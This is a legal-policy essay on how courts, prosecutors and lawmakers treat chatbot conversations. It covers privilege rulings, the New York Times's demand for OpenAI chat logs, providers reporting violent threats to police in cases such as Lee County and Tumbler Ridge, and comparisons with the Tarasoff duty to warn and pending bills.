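Rakoff's point that Claude isn't a lawyer is stronger than his point about the privacy policy. Email companies also reserve the right to disclose messages when the law requires it, yet clients don't lose privilege just by emailing their lawyers. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) says the decision left several questions open, including whether a different privacy policy would change the result and whether a client could claim protection for using AI at a lawyer's direction.

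Courts have given more protection to the chat logs of people who represent themselves. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan protected a self-represented plaintiff's use of ChatGPT as work product, treating the chatbot as a tool for preparing her case. Work-product protection is also harder to lose than attorney-client privilege. Disclosure generally waives it only if the material goes to an opponent or is likely to reach one, and neither happens when someone types a draft into ChatGPT.

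A later decision reached the same result when a litigant sought chat records directly from the provider. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* describes a lawsuit in which Alpha Tech Lending subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and replies of its self-represented opponent, Recchio. He called the subpoena a "fishing expedition". On 4 June 2026, Justice Fischer agreed and found that work-product protection applied.

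These rulings can be reconciled with *Heppner*, but somewhat awkwardly. A person without a lawyer has to do a lawyer's work, so his preparation looks like work product, while someone who has a lawyer but prepares alone may get no protection for typing much the same thing. People in Heppner's position can avoid the problem by asking their lawyers first, but many won't know they need to.

Warrant and privilege questions can arise together, as they did for a securities-fraud defendant named Kim. In June 2026, he asked a federal judge in Manhattan to quash a warrant for his ChatGPT records, arguing that it was too broad and would reveal his defence strategy. Inner City Press (2026) reported that the judge told OpenAI not to respond while she considered his request. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski, she then refused to quash the warrant but left him free to claim privilege over particular items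 later.

Neither approach to legal preparation would help the woman who typed about her boss's car, because she wasn't seeking legal advice or preparing for a lawsuit. Police might need a warrant to get her message from OpenAI, but prosecutors could then read it to a jury.

### The New York Times's demand for 20 million chats

The largest known demand for chats has come from newspapers, not the police. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want evidence of how ChatGPT uses their work. In 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats as part of this case. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the order did not affect OpenAI's enterprise and education customers, or businesses whose agreements with OpenAI already prevented it from storing their data.

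One user objected that the order to preserve chats amounted to mass surveillance. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang replied that an order to preserve documents for a lawsuit was not mass surveillance. Her distinction is reasonable, because preserving a chat doesn't give anyone else permission to read it. But a user who deletes a sensitive chat usually wants it to stop existing, and the order prevented that whether or not anyone read the chat.

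In November 2025, Wang went further and ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI objected and presented itself as a carrier of other people's words. It argued that courts don't let people who sue Google dig through the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users regardless of relevance.

Wang refused to reconsider her order, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in January 2026. The judges accepted that users had privacy interests but weighed them against the plaintiffs' need for evidence. They thought the safeguards adequate because the sample was a small part of OpenAI's tens of billions of logs, the company would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted who could see the chats. Stein also distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls, since users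 had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI.

The safeguards were substantial, and the plaintiffs had no obvious interest in who had written the chats. But the people whose conversations were sampled were not parties to the lawsuit and had no practical way to find out that their chats were included. OpenAI argued for their privacy, but it was also trying to avoid giving evidence to its opponents. Users can benefit when a company argues for their privacy, but they can't rely on it to do so when its interests differ from theirs.

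Stein's point about voluntary disclosure resembles the reasoning in *Miller*, and Rakoff cited Stein's ruling the following month in *Heppner*. Both rulings came before *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court took a narrower view of what it means to share information with a company. *Chatrie* overrules neither, since the Fourth Amendment doesn't govern a newspaper's request for evidence or the scope of privilege, but it makes "the user gave it to the company" a less convincing reason to discount someone's privacy.

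### Proposals for an AI privilege

Sam Altman suggested an "AI privilege" in response to the preservation order. He wrote, in a post that Willison quotes, that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". Such a privilege would go well beyond a warrant rule, because it could keep a chat out of court altogether.

Most reforms proposed since are more modest. Pell and Salgado want a uniform warrant requirement, and the EFF wants companies to notify users and resist bulk demands. Solove comes closer to Altman's idea when he asks whether some data should be off limits to the government even with a warrant, as communications with lawyers and priests generally are. He doesn't specify which data should qualify.

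The best argument for a chatbot privilege is an analogy with psychotherapy. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court recognised a privilege for therapists because patients need to speak frankly. It reasoned that courts would lose little evidence, since without the privilege patients would often not make incriminating statements. A person who asks a chatbot about an addiction or a violent thought may need to speak just as frankly, and may not be able to afford a therapist.

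But people already tell chatbots such things without a privilege. If they would keep doing so, a privilege would deprive courts of evidence such as the prompts prosecutors cited in the Los Angeles fire case. It could also hide evidence that would help an innocent person on trial, such as someone else's confession to the crime. The case for a privilege would be stronger if research showed that people in need stay silent because they fear prosecutors.

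Privileges also usually cover relationships with people who have professional duties. A therapist must normally keep a patient's secrets both in and out of court, and can lose their licence for failing to do so. A privilege for chatbot conversations without similar duties would not protect users from the company itself.

OpenAI has been inconsistent in arguing that chats deserve the same confidentiality as conversations with a doctor. In August 2026, it asked a judge to dismiss a user's privacy lawsuit on the grounds that she had accepted terms saying it might disclose her prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). OpenAI can rely on current law while believing that it should change, but a doctor who wanted patients to speak freely would not normally tell them they had agreed to let him share what they said.

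Unless the privilege covered every chat, someone would also have to separate personal disclosures from routine requests, such as those for recipes. Judges already sort lawyers' emails this way, sometimes by reading the disputed messages in private, but sorting a log of several thousand conversations would be slow.

Lawmakers could instead limit the privilege to services that offer legal or therapeutic help and accept duties like those of a lawyer or therapist. Such a service would have to keep its users' chats away from advertisers and could not train on them without real consent. This would give companies a reason to offer confidentiality before asking courts to protect it. But it would exclude general-purpose chatbots, where many people now type things they would once have told a counsellor.

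## Conversations about violence that did or did not reach the police

In most court cases so far, investigators already had a crime or a suspect when they looked for chats. Sometimes the provider sees a conversation about violence first and has to decide whether to tell anyone. A few of these decisions have become public, mostly because police made an arrest or because somebody died.

### The Lee County arrest

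At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, a woman in Lee County, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she was about to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Shortly after 1 a.m. on 27 September, she wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had got a new gun that day, according to *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'* (Dellinger, 2026). Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers read them, and the company reported them to law enforcement. Deputies detained her at home without incident, and by 30 September she faced a felony charge. It was at least the third such conversation to reach police since August, according to *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* (Downing, 2026).

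Almost everything known about the chat comes from the arrest report. Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026) quotes the technology site Tom's Hardware, which checked the court records and found the charge listed but the arrest report not yet in the file. Anthropic had not commented publicly. The published accounts quote only a few sentences from what Dellinger calls an ongoing conversation. They don't include Claude's replies or the rest of what she wrote that night, either of which could change how serious the threat sounds.

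The remark that made the case famous is third-hand. The sheriff told a local station, WINK News, that the arrested woman had told investigators she uses AI like a "diary". If she said this, she said it after her arrest, when she had an obvious reason to make the messages sound harmless. But the remark comes close to admitting that she wrote them, which a person choosing her words carefully would have avoided.

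Constantin reports that the court appointed a public defender and set an arraignment for 2 November. A defendant hears the charge and usually enters a plea at an arraignment, so the hearing would not have tested the evidence. The press had apparently not reported the outcome by early December. She has been accused but, as far as is known, not convicted.

Most people would consider the messages an emergency if they took them at face value, because she named a target, said the attack would happen right away and mentioned a new weapon. Anthropic had good reason to worry, but typing the messages was not necessarily a crime.

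### Whether a reviewer is "another person"

Prosecutors charged her under Florida Statute 836.10, which makes it a second-degree felony to send, post or transmit a written threat of killing, injury, a mass shooting or terrorism (TechSpot, *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry*, 2026). The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison. The writer must send the threat "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person" (quoted by McArthur of WINK News, 2022).

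The statute doesn't cover a threat in a paper diary because the writer hasn't sent it anywhere. A threat typed into Claude is sent to Anthropic's servers. Claude is not legally a person, but the reviewer who viewed the messages is. On a literal reading of the statute, that is enough for the prosecution.

The literal reading would also cover online notes, draft emails and private documents, because the companies that host them can often read them. Someone who wrote a threatening paragraph in an online document and deleted it the next morning would have committed a felony even if nobody opened the file, because the statute requires only that another person "may" view it. Florida's legislators probably did not mean to punish that. "Send, post or transmit" ordinarily means putting something in front of other people, so it is more natural to read "another person" as someone in the audience the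 writer chose or allowed, which would exclude an employee with access to the server.

The statute's history supports the same conclusion. An earlier version covered only threats sent to the person threatened or to that person's family. In *J.A.W. v. State* (2016), a Florida appeal court threw out a finding against a pupil who had posted on Twitter about shooting up a school, because the state had not shown that the pupil sent the posts to anyone threatened in them. Legislators widened the statute in 2018 and again in 2021 to close this gap for threats posted where anybody could read them, which are different from a private exchange with a machine.

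Both sides could use an older Florida ruling that mentions diaries, *O'Leary v. State* (2013). A man had posted a threat against a relative on his own Facebook page. The court held that he had sent it, because people post on Facebook to communicate with other users. It added that if he had wanted to write for his own contemplation, he could have used a private journal or another medium that other people can't access. The woman's lawyer can argue that she was doing what the court recommended. The prosecutor can reply that Claude isn't such a medium, since Anthropic's staff can access it. Neither point is decisive, because the case was about Facebook and the court mentioned the journal only as a contrast.

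Florida law also requires courts to read an ambiguous criminal statute in the way most favourable to the accused, which seems to support the narrower reading here. The broader reading would also make guilt depend on whether a company lets its employees read chats. If Anthropic let no employee read any chat, the same words typed in the same mood would be lawful, as they would be on a model running on her own laptop. Criminal liability often depends on who can hear a threat, but the speaker usually has some idea who that is.

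The point matters for other people in Lee County besides this defendant. McArthur reported in December 2022 that the authorities there had used the statute to arrest at least two dozen children since the start of 2020, including a boy at the end of fifth grade. When officials use a law this readily, its limits depend heavily on how judges interpret phrases like "another person".

Even under the broad reading, the woman who typed "Some nights I think about setting fire to my boss's car" would not have committed a crime. She reported a thought without announcing a plan, and burning an empty car does not kill or injure anyone. A prosecutor would look at the sentence differently if she had written that her boss would be inside the car.

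### Letters and drawings that nobody sent

Two US federal appeals courts faced a similar issue with violent private writings on paper. They had to decide whether such writings can be "true threats", meaning serious expressions of an intention to commit unlawful violence, which the First Amendment does not protect.

In *Doe v. Pulaski County Special School District* (2002), a boy in Arkansas wrote letters about raping and murdering a girl who had broken up with him. He kept them in his bedroom. A friend found one there, and the boy snatched it away but then let him read it. The boy later talked about the letter with the girl on the phone. The friend eventually took it from the house without permission and gave it to her at school, and the school expelled the boy.

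The court said that a writer can be punished for a threat only if he knowingly or intentionally communicated it to someone, though not necessarily the victim. It upheld the expulsion because the boy had let his friend read the letter and could expect the girl to hear about it. The theft mattered less because, in the court's view, he had already given up the letter's privacy when he handed it back to his friend.

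*Porter v. Ascension Parish School Board* (2004) reached the opposite result. A 14-year-old in Louisiana had drawn his school under attack by armed figures, with a missile launcher and a petrol tanker. He showed the drawing to his mother, his younger brother and a friend who lived with them, then put the sketchpad in a cupboard. Two years later his brother took the pad to his own school without thinking about what was in it, and another child saw the drawing on the bus. The boy who had drawn it spent several nights in jail. The court held that the drawing was not a true threat, because he had made it at home, kept it there and never meant it to leave the house.

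A flagged chat looks more like the Louisiana boy's drawing than the Arkansas letter, because it reached strangers by a route its writer hadn't chosen. The woman in Florida did nothing comparable to handing a letter to a friend, unless typing to Claude counts, and it probably shouldn't. The friend in Arkansas could be frightened and could tell the girl, and did tell her, while Claude by itself could do neither in any sense the court had in mind. The comparison with the drawing is weaker on expectations of privacy, since the boy had no reason to think that anyone outside the house would open the cupboard, whereas a chatbot's published policy states that staff may read flagged chats.

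Neither ruling binds a Florida court, and both arose from school discipline. In *Porter*, the court held that the Constitution protected the drawing but refused to make the principal pay damages, because the law had been too unclear for him to know it was protected. People who come across alarming words have to act before a judge has decided how the law treats them. A Florida jury could acquit the woman and still think that Anthropic was right to call and that the deputies were right to knock on her door. Since 2018, Florida judges have also been able to order guns temporarily removed from a person who poses a significant danger, even if she hasn't been convicted of anything and wasn't addressing anybody.

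### What the writer has to know

The prosecution also has to prove that she was at least reckless, meaning that she consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take her words as threatening violence. The Supreme Court set this requirement in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which a man had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, opening new accounts whenever she blocked him. The Court set aside his conviction because the jury had to find only that a reasonable person would feel threatened.

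Counterman knew that the singer would get his messages. A person who thinks she is writing in a diary expects no reader, so it is hard to see how she could consciously disregard the effect of her words on a reader. Her remark to the investigators, if the sheriff repeated it fairly, is therefore close to a legal defence.

It also makes her predictive expectation matter more than it does elsewhere. When judges decide whether police need a warrant, a mistaken belief in privacy helps a defendant only if society regards it as reasonable. Recklessness depends on what the defendant was actually aware of, so even an unreasonable belief could help her if the jury accepts that she held it.

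A prosecutor would try to show that she knew Anthropic's staff might read her chats. Anthropic's policy is some evidence of that, but people rarely read such policies, and *Counterman* requires awareness of the risk, so it isn't enough that she ought to have known. Fewer than half the people surveyed by Malki and colleagues had heard of a developer's staff reading chats, so a jury could easily believe that she had never thought about it.

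Her own words may be the better evidence against her. A "last chance" sounds like an ultimatum, which people normally give to somebody, and Dellinger says the same message ended by swearing at "you". She may have meant the sheriff, Claude or nobody in particular, and angry people do write to their enemies in diaries. The rest of the conversation would probably show whom she meant, and a jury would need to see it.

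The defence will weaken with each news story about a chatbot company calling the police, because later defendants will find it harder to say they had no idea anyone might read their chats. Because of the publicity about this woman's arrest, a user who types the same words in 2028 could be guilty even though she is not.

### The man who was also sending texts

*They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) uses police and court documents to describe an earlier Florida case in which the chat was only part of the evidence. Starting in March 2026, a man in Palm Beach County repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to rape and murder his ex-girlfriend. He described how he would wait by her car until she came back from volleyball practice and then shoot her. He also talked about harming himself. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which notified the local police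 in May.

Officers identified the woman from the information the FBI passed on. They learned that he had been sending her anonymous texts since the break-up, including one that read "Cant wait to smell you". Prosecutors charged him with stalking and making electronic threats, relying on both the texts and the chats. In August he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

The texts and the chats were stronger evidence together than either would have been alone. The texts had reached her and showed that he was acting on his obsession, but the one in the published account did not mention killing. The chats described a killing in detail, but if he had never contacted her, a lawyer could have presented them as an ugly fantasy. Police told the court that the chats made the threats more credible.

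OpenAI may not have known about the texts. If so, its reviewers had to decide without the evidence that makes their decision look easy in hindsight. They had the same sort of material as a reader of the Arkansas boy's letters, but more of it, including a place and a method. The case is the best public argument for reporting, because the woman had received menacing messages from an unnamed sender and could not have known what he was telling a chatbot. If he had kept his plans in a notebook, the police might have learned of them only by searching his home.

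The defendant in Lee County pleaded guilty, so no judge had to decide whether a threat typed only to ChatGPT is one that "another person" may view, and the stalking charge could rest on the texts. The published account doesn't explain the two-month gap between March and May. OpenAI's software may have missed the early messages, or reviewers may have read them and waited for something more definite.

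OpenAI also told the FBI about a man in Brazil who said he wanted to hire a hit man to kill himself and his eight-year-old son. Brazilian authorities arrested him, according to a BBC report that Waldvogel and De Vynck cite. In 2025 OpenAI had said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This man wanted to die but also threatened a child, and a company that separates self-harm from harm to others will find that some chats involve both.

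### Tumbler Ridge

In mid-2025, OpenAI's safety team found conversations about gun violence on a teenager's account in British Columbia. Some employees debated whether to notify law enforcement. Mother Jones (2026) reports that the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and that the company banned the account for misuse instead. On 10 February 2026, the user killed two family members at home and then five children and an educator at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge. Dozens of other people were hurt, and the attacker died by suicide.

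OpenAI may have applied its own test correctly, since the attack was months away and so not imminent in the ordinary sense. The larger problem seems to be the test itself. Requiring imminence makes sense for a police dispatcher deciding whether to send a car tonight, but much less sense for a company that reads people's early thoughts about violence. Someone who confides in a chatbot over a long period may never write a message suggesting that an attack is imminent, even if the danger is growing.

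Banning the account was an odd middle course. It protected OpenAI from misuse of its product through that account but did nothing for people in Tumbler Ridge. It also prevented the company from seeing what the teenager would have written there next, which made it hard to revisit the decision that the danger was not yet imminent.

It is less clear that a report would have prevented the killings. Local police already knew about other worrying behaviour by the attacker. A report might have led officers to connect the chats with that behaviour and act, but they already had some warning and the attack still happened. Settling the question would require knowing what the chats contained, what the police knew and what they could lawfully have done about a teenager who had not yet committed a crime.

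Altman later apologised for not alerting law enforcement, and OpenAI has said it will be more proactive about referring worrying conversations. But the April 2026 wording of its published test, "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", is nearly the same as the phrase its leaders had applied to the Tumbler Ridge account. Any real change must therefore be in how reviewers interpret those words. OpenAI might now treat a long fascination with shootings as an imminent risk, but users could not tell that from the standard.

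Families of victims have sued OpenAI, and TechSpot reports that British Columbia is suing the company and Altman, alleging that they could have prevented the shooting. These suits give every provider a reason to report more conversations to the police. A company that doesn't report a user before a massacre can expect victims' families to sue, while someone who gets an unnecessary police visit has suffered a smaller harm and may never learn which message caused it.

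A lawsuit in California concerns a later stage, the decision to restore a flagged account. A woman who says a ChatGPT user stalked her alleges that OpenAI's software flagged his account and that the company then restored it. Providers have to reverse some bans because software often flags harmless people. But a user who appeals a ban can explain himself to the company, while the person he has been writing about usually doesn't know there is anything to respond to.

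### A report without the messages

One Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), which relies on reporting by The San Francisco Standard. The man told the newspaper he had been joking. By 4 September, he had not been arrested or charged.

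The company told officers that he "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", but would not show them what he had written. The American Prospect reports that the company cited internal policy for the refusal. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* includes the criticism that the transcripts would have let the police judge the threat for themselves.

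Withholding the log protected some of the man's privacy, since a log may contain months of unrelated confidences and a user can't get it back once the police have a copy. But the police already had his identity and the accusation, and the log was evidence that might have helped him. An officer who reads a stupid joke can sometimes recognize it as one, but has to assume the worst when a large company reports only that a man with a rifle plans to kill its staff. Giving the police the threatening messages and the few around them would have exposed more of his words but perhaps left him under less suspicion.

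The Lee County arrest report quoted the woman's messages and gave the times she sent them. The contrast is hard to explain from Anthropic's published terms because they allow disclosure to prevent serious harm in either case. Brinsa complains that the company's policies describe what it may do but don't specify a threshold, a timetable or who is responsible. The timing in San Francisco is puzzling. If reviewers saw the messages on the Friday and believed them, waiting until Tuesday morning was slow. But they may have seen them only after the weekend, or the company's own guards may have dealt with the immediate risk first.

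Anthropic was also the intended victim. Anyone who receives a threat may call the police, and a shopkeeper would not be expected to weigh a customer's privacy first. Brinsa notes that within days of the messages, guards stopped a man in Anthropic's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. A company is less neutral when it judges a threat to its own staff than when it judges a threat to a stranger, but it also has more information. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks concerning behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", and some of the people it reported to police were already on its security team's list. A user who is angry with the company should therefore expect closer attention than one who is angry with a landlord.

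Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted by Common Dreams, has some sympathy for the company because it could face serious liability if it kept quiet and a crime followed. He also expects the risk of liability to make AI companies "over-disclose", even though they know that some of the people they name should never have been targets.

The diary argument is weaker for this man than for the woman in Florida. Anthropic's employees might see a threat against their chief executive that someone types into the company's own product. He may not have thought of that, but a jury would more easily believe that he had.

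### Mistaken reports and missed threats

These cases are unrepresentative because of how they became public. Sheriffs announce arrests, prosecutors file documents, and journalists investigate massacres. If an officer visits a novelist, accepts her explanation and leaves, there is usually no announcement or court file. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, but Waldvogel and De Vynck, writing that August, knew of only a handful of public criminal cases that began with a report from an AI company.

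The public outcomes don't show which reports were mistaken, because there is no attack whether the police averted a real threat or the threat was never real. The man in San Francisco faced no charge, but people who intend violence sometimes say they were joking, and a visit from the police may change their minds. The woman in Lee County faced a charge, but that shows only that prosecutors thought her words were criminal, and even she may not know whether she would have gone to the sheriff's office.

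When real attackers are very rare, even careful reviewers can end up reporting mostly people who would have hurt nobody. As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 users write something violent in three months and 20 of them mean it. If reviewers correctly report 18 of those 20 and wrongly report only one in 500 of the others, the police receive 18 correct reports and about 200 mistaken ones. A provider that reports only detailed plans would do much better.

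Missed threats are even harder to count. Outsiders learned about the Tumbler Ridge account because the attack happened and The Wall Street Journal then found out about the debate among OpenAI's staff. The suspect in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where two people died, had also discussed a mass shooting with ChatGPT, though OpenAI denies responsibility. Other attackers may have used chatbots without anyone checking. Many banned users presumably also wrote things as alarming as the Tumbler Ridge attacker's messages and then did nothing. Without data on those users, it is impossible to say how clear a warning the attacker's chats were.

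A provider could find out more about its reporting decisions than it has published. It could have outside reviewers judge a random sample of the flagged conversations it decided not to report, without telling them the original decision. It could also ask police forces what they found after each referral. The review would mean more people reading private chats, including many harmless ones, and the police might have to tell a company what they had learned about its customers.

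## How much privacy should count when a user discusses serious harm

Psychotherapists dealt with violent threats made in confidence long before chatbot companies did. Many American states now require therapists to act on the most serious threats, under a rule that grew out of a 1969 killing in California.

### The therapist's duty to protect

In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she got back from Brazil. He didn't name her, but it was easy to work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to help commit Poddar to a mental hospital. Officers detained him, decided he seemed rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior then told staff to take no further steps to confine him. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and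 Poddar killed her that October.

Those are the facts her parents alleged when they sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must sometimes take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim, such as by warning the victim or telling the police. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* explains that an earlier opinion in the same case had required only a warning.

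The duty has three conditions. First, there must be a special relationship, such as the one the court found between therapist and patient, because people ordinarily have no legal duty to control what somebody else does or to warn others about it. Second, the patient must present a serious danger of violence that the therapist recognised, or should have recognised by the standards of the profession. Third, there must be a foreseeable victim, and many later laws require that the therapist be able to identify that person.

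The judges knew from professional bodies that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than right. They said that unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable price to pay" for lives that might be saved. But they recognised that patients carry out few of the threats they make, and said that therapists should not routinely reveal threats. They added that a therapist who has to disclose one should do so discreetly and protect as much of the patient's privacy as possible.

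Moore had already told the police, but Tarasoff was still killed. Her parents' case could go ahead because nobody had warned her. The court held that the officers who released Poddar had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no special relationship with her or Poddar. When people say that a chatbot company should "report" a threat, they nearly always mean telling the police, the step that failed in *Tarasoff*.

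States have responded differently. California wrote the duty into statute and a New Jersey court adopted a version in 1979, according to Mondaq's *Tarasoff, Obsessive Compulsive Disorder and the Duty to Warn*. By 2012, 23 states had statutes mandating some form of the duty. In others, courts impose it, or the law permits therapists to warn but doesn't require them to. The Texas Supreme Court refused to create a duty to warn in 1999. Even a mandatory duty to protect usually requires less than its name suggests. *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* found that no state required therapists to have a patient committed and that a warning was always enough.

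### Whether the duty cost lives

In his *Tarasoff* dissent, Justice William Clark predicted that the ruling would cripple psychotherapy by destroying the confidentiality it depends on. Nobody tested this prediction properly for decades. Ginsberg observed in 2006 that scholars had studied the ruling through legal analysis, disclosure principles and moral philosophy. Ginsberg instead examined the incentives it created.

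In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards then tried to measure the duty's effect on homicide. States had adopted the duty in different years and forms, so he could compare how their homicide rates changed. His fixed-effects model removes lasting differences between states, such as Louisiana always having a higher homicide rate than Vermont. He found that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5%. He attributes the increase to some patients avoiding treatment that would have kept them from violence.

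This effect is surprisingly large. If the rate is per 100,000 people, as homicide rates usually are, a state of 10 million would have 40 more killings a year. People the law kept out of therapy can account for only a small share of killers, so the law would have to change their behaviour a great deal. Edwards reports that the result survived changes to the model and falsification tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. But homicide rose and fell sharply in the years when many states were passing these laws, and a fixed-effects model can't fully remove those swings because their size varied from place to place. Econometricians have since shown that such models can give misleading estimates when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over the years.

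The study also has no observations of patients, so the explanation is an inference. I wouldn't rely on the 5% figure, but the study is still a good reason not to assume that a duty to warn saves lives just because each warning is meant to.

### How much of *Tarasoff* applies to a provider

In its motion to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, OpenAI denied that developing ChatGPT gives it a therapist's special duty to warn, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). It similarly argues that it could not have known what the Florida State University gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

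The requirement of a special relationship is less of an obstacle than OpenAI suggests. The California court compared therapists with doctors who fail to warn a family about a contagious disease, a danger the doctors know about and the family can't see. A provider that has read a plan to kill somebody is in much the same position. It also has some control over the user's access to its product, and Balkin's criteria of trust and dependence fit many people who confide in chatbots.

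The standard of care is harder to apply to people who review chats. The court judged therapists by the ordinary skill of their profession, but chat reviewers have no comparable profession. Moore had also met Poddar and could question him, whereas a reviewer has only a transcript. The parents also alleged that the therapists had actually concluded that Poddar would kill, and Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only for that reason. He rejected liability for therapists who merely should have seen the danger, because he thought predictions of violence were too unreliable.

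Mosk's distinction matters more for a provider than for a therapist. If a provider is liable for what it should have known, it has to search every chat and keep searching harder. If it is liable only for what it knows, it can avoid the duty by not looking. The second rule seems better because it would not require companies to monitor everyone. Most large providers have other reasons to look anyway, such as finding people who use their models for fraud.

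The court could also accept unreliable predictions because a warning does the patient relatively little harm. It contrasted warning a victim with locking up a patient, for which California law required much stronger proof. But a provider's report goes to people who can arrest the user, as happened to the woman in Lee County. The tolerance for mistakes in *Tarasoff* therefore doesn't fully apply to providers' reports.

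Edwards's finding also applies only partly to chatbots. Treatment may make a patient less violent, but nobody has shown that confiding in a chatbot does. If it doesn't, a user who stops confiding because of a reporting rule loses some comfort, but the public is no less safe.

A therapist's duty to warn is an exception to a duty of confidentiality, which chatbot providers don't have. A legislature that required providers to warn victims but left them free to do almost anything else with the same chats would be adopting the exception without the duty of confidentiality. OpenAI, by contrast, has asked for a privilege like a doctor's while denying that it has a therapist's duty to warn.

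### The emergency exception

U.S. federal law allows but does not require a provider to report an emergency. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids the companies it covers from disclosing their users' communications. An exception in section 2702(b)(8) of the U.S. Code (2010) lets a company give them to a government body if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the emergency leaves no time to wait. A provider would not break this statute by doing nothing about a credible murder plan it had read, or by reporting a joke it honestly took for a plan.

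The exception covers danger to "any person", including the user, so a provider may disclose suicidal messages. The danger must be of physical injury, so a threat to damage the boss's empty car doesn't qualify. The provider may disclose only communications "relating to the emergency", which would hardly include six months of chats about a marriage. The recipient must be a government body, so the exception doesn't cover a direct warning to the person in danger, which was needed in Tarasoff.

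Another exception covers messages about a crime if the provider came across them inadvertently. A company would struggle to use it for messages that its safety classifier was built to detect.

The companies' policies go further. Anthropic's lets it disclose chats to prevent serious harm to property. If the Act applies to chatbots, Anthropic would need some other legal ground for reporting a threat that endangers only property. It could argue that users consented by accepting its terms, or that it was the intended recipient of their messages, since the Act lets a recipient agree to disclosure. But the second argument makes a provider look more like the bank in *Miller* and less like a carrier of other people's letters, which would weaken users' privacy claims if police sought their chats without a warrant.

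### Bills and lawsuits that would create a duty

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Canadian ministers began discussing regulating chatbots under a planned online safety law. Earlier versions of the law had dealt mainly with social media, and The Logic pointed out that adding chatbots would mean managing much more intimate and private content.

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and then direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a human being. Providers would have to tell a new regulator what criteria, "if any", they use for notifying the police and how often they have notified them. According to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026),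 fines could reach 5% of a company's worldwide revenue.

The words "if any" mean that a provider could comply without ever calling the police. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that the bill lacked the reporting requirement her province had asked for, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Regulations could still add a requirement, because the bill lets them prescribe further measures for these situations. In *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), MediaPolicy.ca expected a parliamentary committee to take up amendments in the new year.

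Supporters and opponents of a duty to inform the police agree that its wording matters. The law professor Emily Laidlaw told paNOW that any such duty would need to be drafted narrowly to protect users' privacy. An article in the Epoch Times argues that even the present bill gives companies a reason to monitor too much, because its obligations are unclear and its penalties are high. That is a fair worry, since fines would add to the pressure companies already face from lawsuits to treat doubtful cases as dangerous.

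American legislators have mostly regulated what happens inside the chat. Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington passed companion chatbot laws in 2026, and MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists crisis intervention for users who express self-harm among the usual requirements. A California bill, the PAUSE Act, would require companion chatbots to respond to "credible crisis expressions", which the California Assembly defines to include statements of intent to harm others. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes a bill that would make providers liable for injuries to users, even if the providers had taken all reasonable care, and would generally limit the storage of chat logs to two years. The New Jersey bill protects users rather than third parties such as Tarasoff, who was killed by a therapist's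 patient.

Courts may be the first to decide how much privacy should count when a user discusses serious harm. The victims' suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting claim that OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police. British Columbia's own suit alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to do so, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI wants the victims' cases heard in British Columbia. If they stay in California, they will be heard in the state whose courts first imposed a duty on therapists to protect people threatened by their patients.

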